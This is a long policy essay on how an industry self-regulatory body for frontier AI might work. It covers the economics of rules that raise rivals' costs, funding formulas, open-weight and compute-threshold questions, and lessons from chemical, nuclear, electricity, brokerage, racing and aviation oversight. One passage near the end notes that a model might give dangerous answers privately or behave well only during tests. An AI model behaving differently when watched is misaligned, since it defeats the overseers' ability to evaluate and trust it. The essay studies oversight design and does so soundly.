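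Their model has one dominant company, the leader, and many small followers. A new rule benefits the leader if it raises the price the leader can charge by more than it raises the leader's average cost:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the followers' cost of supplying one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost, and s is the leader's market share. When the price rises, e is how strongly customers cut their purchases and f is how strongly followers expand their output.

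Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of the market, e is 1 and f is 2. The left side is then ΔMC ÷ 2.25. If a rule adds 90 cents to the followers' cost of processing a million tokens, the leader can charge 40 cents more without losing sales, so it gains if the rule raises its own cost by less than 40 cents. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, it could charge only 15 cents more. Free open-weight models make customers more sensitive to price by giving them an alternative, so a leader that wants to profit from regulation has a reason to want those models restricted too.

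A filter that checks every answer would raise the cost of each answer, but a test before release costs the same however many customers the model later has. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, explain that marginal costs determine the market price, while a potential entrant looks at its average cost. A fixed testing fee would therefore not let the leading developers raise prices immediately, but it might keep out a competitor that would later have forced them to cut prices.

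Developers can also try to influence a rule through their research. Puller (2006) studies companies that know the regulator may tighten a standard when one of them finds a better way to comply. A developer might hide a good safeguard to avoid a stricter rule, or announce it because the stricter rule would hurt its rivals more. The chance to hurt rivals could therefore lead a developer to fund a filter that makes everyone safer.

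### Leaders and followers

Leaders would usually prefer a compute threshold low enough to cover their closest rivals, while followers would usually prefer one just above the compute their own models use. A fixed testing cost also favours leaders. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a model that earns $10 billion and 5 per cent for one that earns $200 million. A rule that required every developer to employ 50 safety specialists would have a similar effect. Salop and Scheffman cite the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract in coal mining raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines.

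Thomas suggests that an SRO might instead make developers spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. That would shift the burden towards the leading developers. At 2 per cent, a company with revenue of $40 billion would have to spend $800 million, and a start-up with no revenue would have to spend nothing. The start-up might still have a dangerous model, so the spending rule could supplement a test but not replace it.

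A 30-day wait before release would hurt start-ups more than established developers, even if it applied to every model. An established developer can sell its previous model while it waits, whereas a start-up that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing has to raise another $20 million before it earns anything. The wait wouldn't shorten the time each model is on sale, because its replacement would also arrive 30 days later. Trailing developers would be hurt more if the body reviewed models from familiar companies faster.

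An exemption for existing models would help the companies that already have them. A newcomer would have to pay for tests and wait for the results, even if its model were no more capable than an exempt one. The exemption could expire after a year, which would give customers time to adjust without permanently favoring older models.

The effects of a slowdown depend on its design, and even a rule that treats every developer the same can hurt followers. If the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone stops training for six months, the rival needs ten months instead of four to match the leader's current model. The leader can therefore sell the best product for much longer.

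A slowdown based on levels of ability, like the one Amodei proposes, could do the opposite. If the leader reaches a level four months before its rival but needs six months to build the required safeguards, the rival arrives two months before the leader can continue. If the leader shares the safeguards, both resume together and the lead is gone. If it keeps them secret and the rival also needs six months, the leader regains its four-month lead. The supervisor should therefore require developers to share safety methods during a slowdown, which would help the followers and get the safeguards into use sooner.

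Customers may lose from either design. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in the suit) on 18 September, seeking to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They claim that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies supported it.

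Salop and Scheffman's model gives some support to the subscribers' concern, since a rule that raises every company's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter the market. But public support for an essay is weak evidence of an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

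### Closed and open-weight developers

Suppose the industry body requires developers to monitor misuse after release and to withdraw a model within a day of being ordered to. A closed developer runs the model on its own or rented computers, so it can comply fairly cheaply. An open-weight developer can't comply, because it doesn't control the copies others have downloaded. This rule resembles the standard Salop and Scheffman describe, which excludes rivals at almost no cost to the firm that benefits, but it also addresses a real difference in risk.

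To separate the safety argument from the commercial one, testers could compare a new open-weight model with the models people can already download. If the new model gives no more help with a biological weapon than the existing ones, blocking it protects hardly anyone and mainly benefits companies that sell closed models. If it gives a lot more help, the supervisor should block it, even though the same companies benefit.

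Secret tests could also favor the larger closed developers. Thomas suggests that developers lend research and safety staff to the technical committees that write the audit rules. If these people also wrote the secret questions, the tests would be secret only from companies that had not sent anyone. A small open-weight developer is less likely to have an engineer to spare. The body could avoid this by having only its permanent staff write and store the questions, and by barring those staff from joining a developer until the questions were no longer in use.

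Some very large companies support open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter supporting the release of open-weight models, and Meta, Microsoft and the software company Palantir also signed it. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that the letter had more than 50 signatures when Cohere joined. Cohere argued that the people who use the technology should control it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because businesses that run downloaded models themselves need chips. Microsoft signed despite its large stake in OpenAI, so a company's vote on an open-weight rule may be hard to predict from its investments.

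### Compute and efficiency

A compute threshold favors developers that get good results from less training compute. Cohere presented itself as one of them in its 2025 response to the White House's AI plans. It argued that adding computing power alone could not ensure dominance, and claimed that it already used many of the efficient methods that DeepSeek had recently shown.

A capability test would remove that advantage. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argues for such a test in a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview because smaller models are becoming more capable (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Google has ample computing power, so it would benefit if efficient rivals came under the same rules. That is a reason to check Walker's argument, but doesn't make it wrong.

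Other rules would have the reverse effect. A limit on the computing power used for research, which Amodei considered before he turned to levels of ability, would most restrict companies that rely on large experiments, while efficient developers could continue much as before. It might also encourage everyone to find more efficient methods, so it could slow progress less than expected.

### American and foreign companies

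An American testing requirement would cost foreign developers more if they had to send staff and documents to an unfamiliar body, especially one in which they had no vote. If other governments automatically accepted the body's approvals, American developers would also gain because one test at home would open several markets. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, warns that other countries could end up adopting standards they had little part in writing. For example, an American body concerned with national security might overlook failures in local languages.

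A rival system could reduce that advantage. China and 28 other countries have created the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). If its members developed their own tests, American companies might have to pass a second set to sell in those countries, while Chinese companies would already know the tests.

American restrictions can also help foreign developers. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Gomez (2026) argued in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* that countries were dangerously dependent on a handful of large technology companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Gomez had prepared for years for such a cut-off. Cohere sells AI that governments and businesses can control themselves, so every sudden American restriction improves its sales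 pitch. A slowdown that applied only to American developers would help foreign ones even more directly, by giving them time to catch up.

### Cloud providers and business users

In an essay on AI standards, Yoo describes a chain of data providers, model developers, companies that adapt models and companies that deploy them, and argues that standards clarify who does what. Standards also determine who pays. If a standard requires the bank that deploys a model to test it for fraud, the bank bears the cost. A developer required to do the testing can test once and spread the cost among all its customers, but it can't foresee every use.

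Cloud providers would have to pay for systems to identify customers and record large training runs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would also gain valuable information about competitors, because they rent computing power to companies whose AI products compete with their own. A customer's records could show when its next model was due. The supervisor should receive these records directly, or the providers should keep them from staff who work on AI models.

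These providers could also hurt a rival by charging it more for computing power, a tactic that Salop and Scheffman call a vertical price squeeze. An industry body could make this easier if its rules let developers use only a few approved data centres. It could reduce the risk by publishing security requirements that any data centre could meet.

A slowdown in training would probably reduce orders for chips and cloud services. Nvidia's Huang has called the warnings about AI "irresponsible", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He may well believe this, but Nvidia also has more to lose from a pause than most companies. Business users are more divided. A software company may want the next model immediately, while a bank may welcome a 30-day wait if it can use the model during that time to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems.

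### Who would pay?

Suppose the industry body needs $200 million a year and its members are the eight developers from the voting example, each with between 3 and 30 per cent of their combined training compute. It could charge them equally or in proportion to their compute. Congress could instead fund it with a levy on computing power, the method Thomas preferred by July. A levy of 0.05 per cent on $400 billion of compute spending would raise $200 million.

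The table assumes that the eight developers account for half of that spending, divided in proportion to their training compute. The largest then spends $60 billion and the smallest $6 billion.

| Formula | Largest developer pays | Smallest developer pays | Share of the budget that comes from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $25 million, or 0.04 per cent of its compute spending | $25 million, or 0.42 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
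| Split by compute | $60 million, or 0.1 per cent | $6 million, or 0.1 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Levy on all compute spending | $30 million, or 0.05 per cent | $3 million, or 0.05 per cent | 37.5 per cent |

Splitting the body's costs equally gives each developer a good argument for an equal vote, but it also gives the smallest developers the strongest reason to keep its budget low. If the body wanted to spend another $80 million on biological tests, each developer would owe $10 million more, which the largest would hardly notice.

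Splitting fees by compute is fairer to small developers but gives the large ones more influence. In a voluntary body, the largest three could threaten to leave and withdraw $150 million in fees, twice as much as under an equal split. A law could make the fees compulsory, but the largest developers would still argue that they deserve more votes because they pay most of the fees. They would also have a small reason to undercount their compute, since a developer that reported a 28 per cent share instead of 30 would save $4 million.

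Under the levy, no developer could punish the body by withholding its fee, provided the government collected the money and Congress didn't have to approve it every year. Influence would shift to the cloud providers that paid the levy and to Congress, which could change the rate. The providers would probably pass the cost on, but a customer with a $1 million bill would pay only $500 more. Many customers who have nothing to do with frontier models would pay too, and some would object.

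The levy would also have to cover computing in a company's own data centres. Otherwise Google could avoid much of it while a rival that rented chips paid in full. The difference would be tiny with a levy of 0.05 per cent, but it would grow if Congress raised the rate to pay for more tests.

Gondwe's condition for industry funding is that a law requires it and someone independent of the companies administers it. The levy meets that condition most easily. If Congress rejected the levy, the next best choice would be compulsory fees based on compute, collected by the supervisor, with no extra votes for companies that pay more.

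### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

In September, Gomez made the best-known case against the leaders, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them for the whole world and deciding how fast the technology should progress, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules and published no criteria for other companies to qualify. Twenty-five years later, Gomez writes, there were still only three. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them. The first precedent is a warning about the auditors that a standards body certifies. The second resembles the AI industry's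 request for an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that this request has also worried lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, and its customers include banks and defence ministries, which might demand a certificate from the new body. He therefore has a stake in who writes the standards even if Cohere's models never cross a compute threshold. His alternative also gives industry a role. He told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). His position is a stronger objection to the authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning than to an SRO whose supervisor can rewrite its rules.

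Thomas argues that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. He thinks entrenchment is a greater danger for small stockbrokers. Newcomers and their investors could also use the public comment period to object to a rule before it took effect. Axios, however, expects start-ups and open-source developers to face a "much steeper climb" because the leaders already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

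Thomas's argument about cost holds for the eight developers in the example, since even an equal fee of $25 million is less than half a per cent of the smallest developer's compute spending. It is less convincing for a newcomer just above the threshold. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example, on 20,000 chips for 117 days, would cost about $112 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, rather than billions. Salaries and failed experiments could multiply that cost, but a $25 million fee would still matter. If fees were proportional to compute, a newcomer with 0.5 per cent of the total compute would pay only $1 million.

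The argument is even weaker under a capability test. On the same assumptions, a small model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million to train, so a $10 million set of tests would cost five times as much as the training. Once a capability test replaced the compute threshold, as Thomas eventually wants, many regulated companies might not be spending billions.

Gomez's complaint is also about more than cost. A rule that costs little to follow can still exclude a whole type of product, as a duty to recall downloaded copies would. When Frazier raised the fear of a regulatory moat in the podcast, Walker answered that a new body should learn from older ones about boards and incentives, and that standards should rest on evidence. Those are good principles, but a newcomer still wouldn't know who would decide what the evidence shows.

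Better evidence could settle much of the dispute. Salop and colleagues observed in 1984 that economists had done very little to test whether companies' search for profit or a genuine public problem explained a given regulation, and added that both explanations can be true at once. Researchers can rule out the profit motive if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring the leaders monopoly profits, but a rule that could do so may still be worth having.

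For AI, the supervisor could publish four figures every year:

- what compliance costs the smallest covered developer, including the cost of delay, as a share of its spending on models
- how long reviews take for board members' companies and for everyone else
- how often closed and open-weight models fail when testers find the same level of danger
- how many new developers cross the threshold, and how many stop just below it

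If costs stayed below, say, 1 per cent, review times were similar and new companies kept arriving, Thomas would look right. If start-ups stayed just below the threshold and reported that investors would not pay for the tests, Gomez would have a strong case. With only a dozen developers to compare, it might take several years before anyone could be confident. The body should start collecting the figures on its first day, because measuring how many newcomers it deterred requires knowing how many there were before.

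The remedies also have to match the complaint, because giving start-ups a board seat doesn't help one that can't pay for a test.

| Complaint | Remedy | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers can't afford the fees | An exemption from fees, though not from tests, below a set level of spending | The cost of waiting for a result |
| Tests cost too much, or the tester depends on the companies it judges | Publicly funded tests | The developer's own staff time |
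| The leaders write rules for everyone | Board seats for entrants, plus public comment | A few seats can still lose every vote |
| Reviews take longer for newcomers | The same deadline for everyone, with published review times | A test may be unsuited to a new type of model |
| Customers demand a certificate that an exempt developer can't get | Voluntary certification at a low fixed price | The certificate may become compulsory in practice |

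A complete exemption for small developers would be simpler, but it could exempt a cheap model that helps people make weapons. Exempting them only from fees avoids that problem if someone else pays for the tests. Britain has taken some steps towards public funding. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the autumn budget gave the government's AI Security Institute another £120 million. A separate biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a public programme may depend partly on the goodwill of leading developers.

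Seats for entrants would be the hardest remedy to design, because future competitors don't exist yet and a start-up that wins a seat may lose interest in helping newcomers once it has grown. An investor in several young companies might represent them better, but such investors often own shares in the leading developers too. The seats could go to developers below the threshold for two-year terms. A developer that crossed the threshold during its term would have to give up the seat and stand for election with the other members.

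## How well have such bodies worked in other industries?

Industry bodies that set rules for their members have existed for decades in other industries, but their effects on safety are hard to measure. In some industries, such as nuclear power, nearly every company joined at about the same time, so researchers have almost no outsiders to compare with the members. The American chemical industry is the best-studied exception.

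### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

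The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. This fits Nash's finding that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, so it could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

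King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories.

Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that counts as a reportable spill. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each factory with others like it:

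relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a factory of that size and type in that year

Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, tended to be dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly.

That second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox used a model that compares each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so this is a weak test. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it did not improve them.

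Over the same ten years the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which a trade association could easily have claimed as a success. But the decline sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have focused on those companies. Membership can hide careless companies by making them look the same as careful ones.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three obstacles to self-regulatory programmes. The first is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to improve their image. The second is moral hazard, in which companies make less effort after joining because nobody checks. The third is free-riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it.

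Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the earlier study because companies chose whether to join the programme. If those with the most difficult pollution problems joined to get help, their slow progress might be weak evidence of the programme's effect. They studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

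In the raw figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared equivalent plants, the members' advantage disappeared. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised this pollution by 7 to 9 per cent.

This method assumes that a cleaner process developed for the New Jersey plant is not also used in Louisiana, which may not always be true. But the two studies used different methods, and neither found any benefit. Both studies' data end before 2002, when outside certification began, so the results do not show that a stricter version of Responsible Care would have failed.

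Responsible Care's design should worry the companies planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The White House Accord improves on that design by requiring outside auditors, but a developer with weak controls could still sign it and look as careful as the other signatories.

### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO's teams, which include experts from other companies, visit a plant, watch the staff at work and report what they are doing badly.

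David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that INPO worked because it concentrated on learning about risks, left punishment to the government, and used reviewers who knew what to look for. He thinks a review by people without that knowledge can be worse than none. Victor credits INPO with making the nuclear industry safer and more profitable, though he sits on its advisory board and gives no figures.

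American reactors performed much better after 1980. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, large operators bought badly run plants, and some of the weakest plants closed. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to show how a company would have done without it.

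Still, INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. A serious accident at one plant could have led the government to close all of them, so a careful company had good reason to confront a careless one. The industry's mutual insurer also required membership in INPO and took INPO's ratings into account, which made a bad review expensive.

The NRC stood behind INPO. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore stay polite most of the time and still have some power when a company ignored it.

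Even this system missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By 2002, leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the damage was growing. Workers found the hole after the NRC ordered operators to check for cracks in similar reactors.

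INPO's early members also had little reason to hide what they knew from one another. Most were local monopolies whose prices state officials set, so a company that taught another how to run a reactor safely did not lose customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers. Victor accepts that few of them will want to lend key employees to a review body or risk losing trade secrets. He proposes that the body instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. That could solve the staffing problem, but a developer would still have to show its methods to people who might later work for a rival.

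### Electricity: the same body with and without legal force

NERC is a useful case because it has written both voluntary and mandatory standards. Its standards were still voluntary on 14 August 2003, when power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and started a blackout. The local company's alarm system had failed, so its operators did not realise how much of the network they were losing. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

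American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and since June 2007 companies have faced fines that could initially reach $1 million a day for each violation.

The eastern United States has not had a blackout of that size since, but such blackouts were already rare, so this is only weak evidence that mandatory rules work. Their value is clearer from what happened where NERC did not have them.

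In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and caused rolling blackouts. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended that companies protect their equipment against the cold, but NERC relied on a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a much worse storm froze power plants and gas supplies, leaving more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without electricity. Texas counted 246 deaths from the storm. Mandatory national standards on preparing for cold weather took effect in April 2023.

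By 2011 NERC had the legal power to write a standard, and FERC could have ordered it to do so. Neither used its power in time, so the government backstop did not help prevent the next disaster.

### Stockbrokers: what the watchdog missed

Most of the AI proposals would copy FINRA, by far the largest of these bodies. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, and Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA's record consists mostly of the failures that came to light, because nobody knows how many investors would have lost money without it.

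One of the worst happened at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both ran and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents. With a gap of 25 cents instead of 12.5, an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would pay an extra $125.

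Soon after the findings became public, dealers in several of the largest stocks began using odd eighths and the gaps narrowed sharply. In 1996 the SEC criticised the NASD for failing to police its members, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The NASD had far more information than the two professors, who were able to discover the problem because outsiders could get the prices.

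Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, was much harder to see from outside. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq and served on the board of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. He ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, though FINRA's own review found that its examiners had missed warning signs at his brokerage. The SEC, which did have authority over the advisory business, received six substantial complaints over 16 years but never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. Public supervision failed at least as much as self-regulation did. A frontier AI supervisor could make the same mistake as the SEC by accepting a developer's test results without repeating any of the tests.

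Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. Bennett says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply properly. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect.

FINRA recently gained the power to label a high-risk brokerage as "restricted", but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, so investors received no warnings from it. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to see more misconduct than FINRA does. A firm can also escape the label by cutting its staff when FINRA first identifies it, which could explain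 some of the difference.

FINRA may now become more lenient with firms. In August 2026 it published a review of its enforcement that it had commissioned from a former SEC commissioner and a law professor. The review's 24 recommendations include letting firms challenge demands for documents before a neutral decision maker, giving them more credit for cooperation and setting time limits on disciplinary cases, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*. FINRA had not announced which recommendations it would adopt.

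Some of these changes would make the process fairer, but a general five-year limit would be risky for AI because a developer might hide a bad test result for longer than that. If a developer hides evidence, the five years should start when the regulator discovers it.

### Racehorses: a harm that everyone can count

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has an unusually clear measure of success, the number of horses that die after racing injuries per 1,000 starts. Its safety rules took effect in July 2022. They still don't apply in a few states, mostly because of lawsuits or disputes with the Authority, so those states can serve as a comparison group.

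| Racing deaths per 1,000 starts | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks under the Authority's rules | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| Tracks outside its rules | 1.63 | 1.76 |

These figures come from the Authority itself. By 2024 the death rate at tracks under its rules was about half the rate elsewhere, but the two groups of tracks probably differed before the rules began. Tracks outside the system may have cheaper horses, poorer surfaces or less money for vets. The national rate had also been falling for years, from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.25 in 2022, and the Authority's rules were in effect for only the last six months of that period.

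The death rate at covered tracks fell by 0.33 per 1,000 starts in one year, much faster than the earlier national trend of about 0.06 a year, which is some evidence that the rules helped. The rise at the other tracks is weaker evidence. If they had 40,000 starts in 2024, a rate of 1.76 would be about 70 deaths, and chance alone could easily add or subtract 16 deaths. A better study would compare the same tracks before and after they joined, and adjust for differences in horses and track surfaces.

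Even so, racing shows how useful a public measure of safety can be. If deaths rise, the Authority cannot easily deflect criticism by pointing to a list of good management practices, as a chemical company could. The death rate also helps the FTC, which has no special knowledge of horses, easily notice when something is wrong.

### Aircraft: when the company's staff know more than the regulator

The FAA authorises employees of aircraft makers to check much of a design on its behalf. This arrangement doesn't use an industry body, but it divides the work similarly and for the same reason: the companies employ most of the people who understand their aircraft. It seemed to work very well for a long time. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline.

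Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed abroad in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had made it more powerful during development, but the FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not know this. Boeing later admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived that group.

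Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The employees' legal duty was to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. The safety officers that Thomas wants inside each AI developer would be in much the same position.

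The FAA's staff had examined the software, but some of them relied on an older description of it. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise rely on an outdated description of a model that gained a dangerous ability in its last weeks of training.

### What separates the better records from the worse ones?

The table gives the most likely explanation for each record, but these explanations are unproven because the industries differ in many ways and none of the cases is a controlled experiment.

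| Body or system | Record | Condition that seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | No benefit that two studies could detect | No penalties or outside checks |
| INPO | Large improvement, shared with other causes | Shared reputation, skilled reviewers and a strong public regulator |
| NERC | Widely ignored some dangers until rules became mandatory | Sanctions, and a supervisor able to order a standard |
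| FINRA and the NASD | Serious failures, some found by outsiders | Public prices exposed one fraud, while hidden accounts concealed another |
| Horseracing Authority | Falling deaths, with an imperfect comparison | Harm that outsiders can count |
| Delegated checks on the 737 MAX | Two fatal crashes after years of good results | A supervisor that depended on the company for key facts |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". An enforcer inside the industry may go easy on a member or use the rules against a rival, while an uninformed outsider cannot tell who deserves a penalty. Independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups can sometimes fill this role instead of a government. If they have good enough information, they can put pressure on a company, as Christie and Schultz did with Nasdaq's prices.

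### How frontier AI compares

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Lawfare reports that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress, and a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for every developer. But customers can tell AI developers apart better than most people could chemical companies in 1990. If one developer's agents attack a bank, its rivals may suffer from new regulation but still win customers from that developer. Developers therefore have less reason to help a careless competitor than INPO's members had.

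With so few AI developers, each is less likely to leave the work to others than in an industry with hundreds of companies. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that in a smaller group, one or two members may care enough about the result to pay more than their share. A leading AI developer might fund good tests for everyone because it would lose so much from a general ban. But a body with a dozen members is easier to capture than FINRA, as Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, points out in the Washington Examiner.

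Harm is much harder to observe in AI than in horse racing. Outsiders can count agents that attack real companies, but they can't see when a model gives one dangerous answer in private or behaves well only during tests. The worst harms might also be irreversible. NERC got mandatory standards after one blackout and could improve them after the next, but improving AI standards after a model has helped someone release a new virus may be too late.

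AI also changes faster than the other technologies. A nuclear reactor may run for 40 years or more with nearly the same design, so a lesson from one accident stays useful for decades. AI developers replace their best models several times a year, so a lesson about one model's weaknesses may not apply to its successor. An AI body would therefore have to spend more of its money on finding new dangers and less on enforcing old rules.

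INPO, Responsible Care and NERC's mandatory standards all followed disasters that frightened the public or legislators. By the autumn of 2026, AI had produced some alarming incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing comparable to Bhopal. Victor doubts that these incidents are enough to inspire serious self-regulation. He also thinks the American government may no longer be able to credibly threaten stricter rules, whoever is president. If so, the companies would have to build a body without a regulator like the one that helped make INPO effective. Victor would start with the big developers in the United States and add others later, which is practical but would leave the early members under little outside pressure.

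### Does the answer have to be a federal supervisor?

Steele, a policy specialist at the Roosevelt Institute, draws on the history of finance to argue that an SRO can only supplement public rules. He also worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at everyone else's expense. The record in other industries mostly supports him. INPO operated alongside a federal regulator, the NRC, and NERC became much stronger when Congress gave its standards legal force. But the Madoff fraud and the 737 MAX crashes show that a public framework can also fail if the agency accepts what a company tells it without checking.

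Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, any federal AI supervisor would ultimately answer to the White House. He would rather have an independent board write the standards and auditors check whether developers follow them.

He thinks the companies have already built much of what such a board would need. They publish safety frameworks, consult outside experts and review risky uses of their systems. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks the companies still lack someone independent to check that they did what they promised. He argues that a company's own structure isn't enough, citing OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief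 executive and could not.

Gadinis uses international accounting as a model. In 1973 professional bodies of accountants founded a committee in London to write standards, and accountants ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a full-time board replaced the committee. Its members had to leave their firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

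This history supports part of his case. The club became independent because a public regulator withheld something the club wanted until it reformed. American agencies could do the same to an AI standards body by declining to use its certificates until its members gave up control. The agencies would not need power over individual releases, so a president would have fewer ways to abuse the arrangement.

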